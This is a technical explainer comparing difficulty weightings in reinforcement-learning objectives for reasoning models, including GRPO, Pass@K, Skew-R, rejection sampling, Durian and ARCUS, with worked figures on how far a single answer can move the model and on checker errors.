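The log-odds objective gives a question the model nearly always solves the same weight as one it nearly always fails. Someone who mainly wants the model to solve new questions will prefer a weight that falls as p rises. One way to derive such a weight is to change the measure of success.

Pass@K is the probability that at least one of K answers is correct, 1 − (1−p)^K. It suits uses where a person or program can check several attempts and keep the best. Its difficulty weight is K(1−p)^(K−1), where (1−p)^(K−1) is the probability that the other K − 1 attempts all fail. This factor appears because one more success changes the result only if the others have failed. With K = 4, increasing the solve rate by one percentage point from 0.05 raises Pass@4 by about 3.4 points. The same increase from 0.5 raises it by only half a point, since four attempts already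 succeed 94% of the time.

Thrampoulidis and colleagues derive an unbiased estimate of this gradient. The estimate weights each answer by how often K − 1 answers drawn from the rest of its group would all be wrong. Small groups can therefore produce no update. For example, when K = 4, a group of eight answers with six or seven correct produces none, because it has fewer than three wrong answers.

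In 2025, Chen and colleagues instead started from GRPO's advantages and adjusted them to get a Pass@K method. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that, in large groups, this method performs gradient ascent on the arcsine of the square root of Pass@K, just as GRPO does with p in place of Pass@K. Because the method can remove nearly all training on questions of medium and low difficulty, Chen and colleagues also proposed mixing its advantage, weighted by μ, with the ordinary GRPO advantage, weighted by 1 − μ. But where μ is large, the Pass@K advantage is close to zero, so the mixture is roughly 1 − μ times the GRPO advantage unless K is small compared with the group size.

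Thrampoulidis and colleagues call this simpler rule Skew-R. Its objective is arcsin(√p) + √(p(1−p)). The first term is half of GRPO's objective, and the second is the standard deviation of the reward. The second term is largest at p = 0.5, so they interpret it as a regulariser, a term that discourages fitting the training questions too closely. The sum is still highest at p = 1, so maximising it still means answering the question correctly every time. They connect the rule to the training of Kimi 1.5, a reasoning model whose developers sampled questions with probability proportional to 1 − p. Sampling a question less often has the same average effect as shrinking its update.

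A related proposal replaces the standard deviation with the entropy of the reward, multiplied by an adjustable strength λ. This leaves some weight on nearly solved questions, where Skew-R leaves almost none. When λ is above about 1.5, the objective peaks below p = 1, so maximising it would keep some answers wrong. Experiments would have to show whether that helps on new questions, and Thrampoulidis and colleagues leave a systematic comparison of objectives to future work.

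Rejection sampling is older and simpler. The training program samples several answers, discards the wrong ones, and raises the average log-probability of the rest. The average score of a correct answer is ∇p/p, so the difficulty weight is 1/p and the objective is log p. With a fixed number M of answers, some groups contain no success and the program skips them. From Davis and Recht's formula, the objective is then

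Pass@1 + Pass@2/2 + … + Pass@M/M,

which approaches log p, apart from a constant, as M grows. Rejection sampling is thus a blend of Pass@K objectives, although the procedure never mentions them. To climb log p exactly, the program can keep sampling until it has a set number of correct answers, but a question at p = 0.01 then needs about 100 attempts for each one.

The logarithm is meant to make training resemble supervised learning, where a model learns by raising the log-probability of a known correct answer. Davis and Recht note that the two objectives coincide only if the question has a single correct answer. When many solutions are correct, they know of no rigorous reason to prefer the logarithm.

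### How far one answer can move the model

The update on an extreme question depends heavily on one or two unusual answers. Giving such questions more weight lets each of those answers move the model further, which is a common drawback of these weightings. The table compares the advantage of a lone success or failure with that of the same kind of answer in an evenly split group.

| Method | Lone success in 8 | Lone failure in 8 | Lone success in 64 |
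|---|---|---|---|
| No division | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.97 |
| GRPO | 2.65 | 2.65 | 7.94 |
| Division by the variance or mean absolute deviation | 4 | 4 | 32 |
| Skew-R | 4.63 | 0.66 | 15.6 |
| Pass@4, unbiased estimate | 15.3 | 0 | 15.8 |

This matters mainly because some lone successes may be false. A checker may accept an answer that reached the right number by faulty reasoning, or the reference answer may be wrong. Suppose the model can't solve a question and the checker accepts 1% of its wrong answers. The question's apparent solve rate is then 0.01. In large groups, GRPO gives it 5 times the weight of an evenly split question, and division by the variance gives it 25 times the weight. In groups of eight, the figures are 1.4 and 2.0. On easy questions, the checker can reject a correct answer because its format is unexpected, which creates a lone failure. Skew-R and Pass@K largely ignore such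 a failure, while the symmetric methods penalise it heavily.

### Sharing a divisor among similar questions

*Enhancing Multi-Modal LLMs Reasoning via Difficulty-Aware Group Normalization* (2026) argues that GRPO's own divisor is already too sensitive to groups that are almost all correct or almost all wrong. It adds that the problem is worse for models that reason about images, because they can misread the image as well as make reasoning errors. Its method, Durian, still subtracts each group's own mean, but it sorts questions into classes of similar difficulty and divides by one standard deviation per class. Durian judges difficulty by the visual complexity of the image and the model's confidence in its answers.

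Whether this reduces the influence of a lone answer depends on how well the sorting works. If a class contains only questions with p = 0.05, its divisor, the standard deviation of all their rewards, is 0.218. A lone success in eight then has an advantage of 4.0, well above GRPO's 2.65. Perfect sorting would thus restore the large-group weighting, which is weaker in small groups. If half the questions in the class have p = 0.05 and half have p = 0.5, the divisor is 0.447 and the lone success has an advantage of 1.96. Durian therefore reduces the influence of extreme groups only when its classes mix solve rates. Within a class, it weights questions as the unnormalised update does.

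*Enhancing Multi-Modal LLMs Reasoning via Difficulty-Aware Group Normalization* reports an average gain of 11.3% across five benchmarks, with Durian added to GRPO and DAPO. The paper's lay summary describes this as an improvement to an existing open model. If the baseline is that model before reinforcement learning, the figure includes the benefit of all the training and doesn't isolate the effect of the shared divisor.

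### Choosing which questions to draw

A training program can also change how often each question appears without changing the advantages. A question's total weight is its difficulty weight times the probability of drawing it, so every sampling rule implies an objective. IS-GRPO samples questions at rates that cancel GRPO's weighting, while ARCUS, proposed by Okonkwo and colleagues, concentrates sampling on questions near a chosen solve rate.

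For each question, ARCUS estimates ψ = arcsin(√p), the variance-stabilised form of the solve rate p, and updates the estimate and its uncertainty whenever the question appears. It scores each question by how close the estimate is to a target, using a bell-shaped curve, and by the question's predicted chance of producing a mixed group. It draws 25% more questions than it needs, discards the silent groups and applies the ordinary GRPO update to the rest.

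The target starts at a solve rate of 50% and moves towards harder questions as long as the predicted share of mixed groups stays within three percentage points of the best achievable. With groups of eight and accurate estimates, the target stops at a solve rate of about a third. With groups of 64, it could fall to about 5%, since even very hard questions then usually get at least one correct answer.

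ARCUS's sampling rule outweighs the division by σ. With the target at 0.5 and accurate estimates, ARCUS draws a question at p = 0.05 less than 1% as often as one at p = 0.5. In groups of eight, GRPO's division multiplies the harder question's relative weight by only 1.33. Anyone comparing divisors therefore needs to know how the questions were sampled.

In the same experiments that tested dynamic sampling, ARCUS raised average accuracy by 2.8 to 2.9 points over GRPO on three models. The figures for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B follow.

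| Method | Answers generated, relative to GRPO | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.00 | 34.8% |
| Dynamic sampling | 2.94 | 36.5% |
| ARCUS without extra questions | 1.00 | 37.0% |
| ARCUS | 1.25 | 37.6% |

ARCUS takes weight away from very easy and very hard questions. It beat dynamic sampling, which leaves the relative weights of questions unchanged, by 1.1 points with fewer than half as many answers. The results of DisCO and DGPO instead favour giving extreme questions more weight. These findings may still be compatible, because with groups of eight, extreme questions mostly produce silent groups. ARCUS avoids sampling those groups, while DisCO and DGPO change how much the model learns from the few mixed groups that extreme questions produce.
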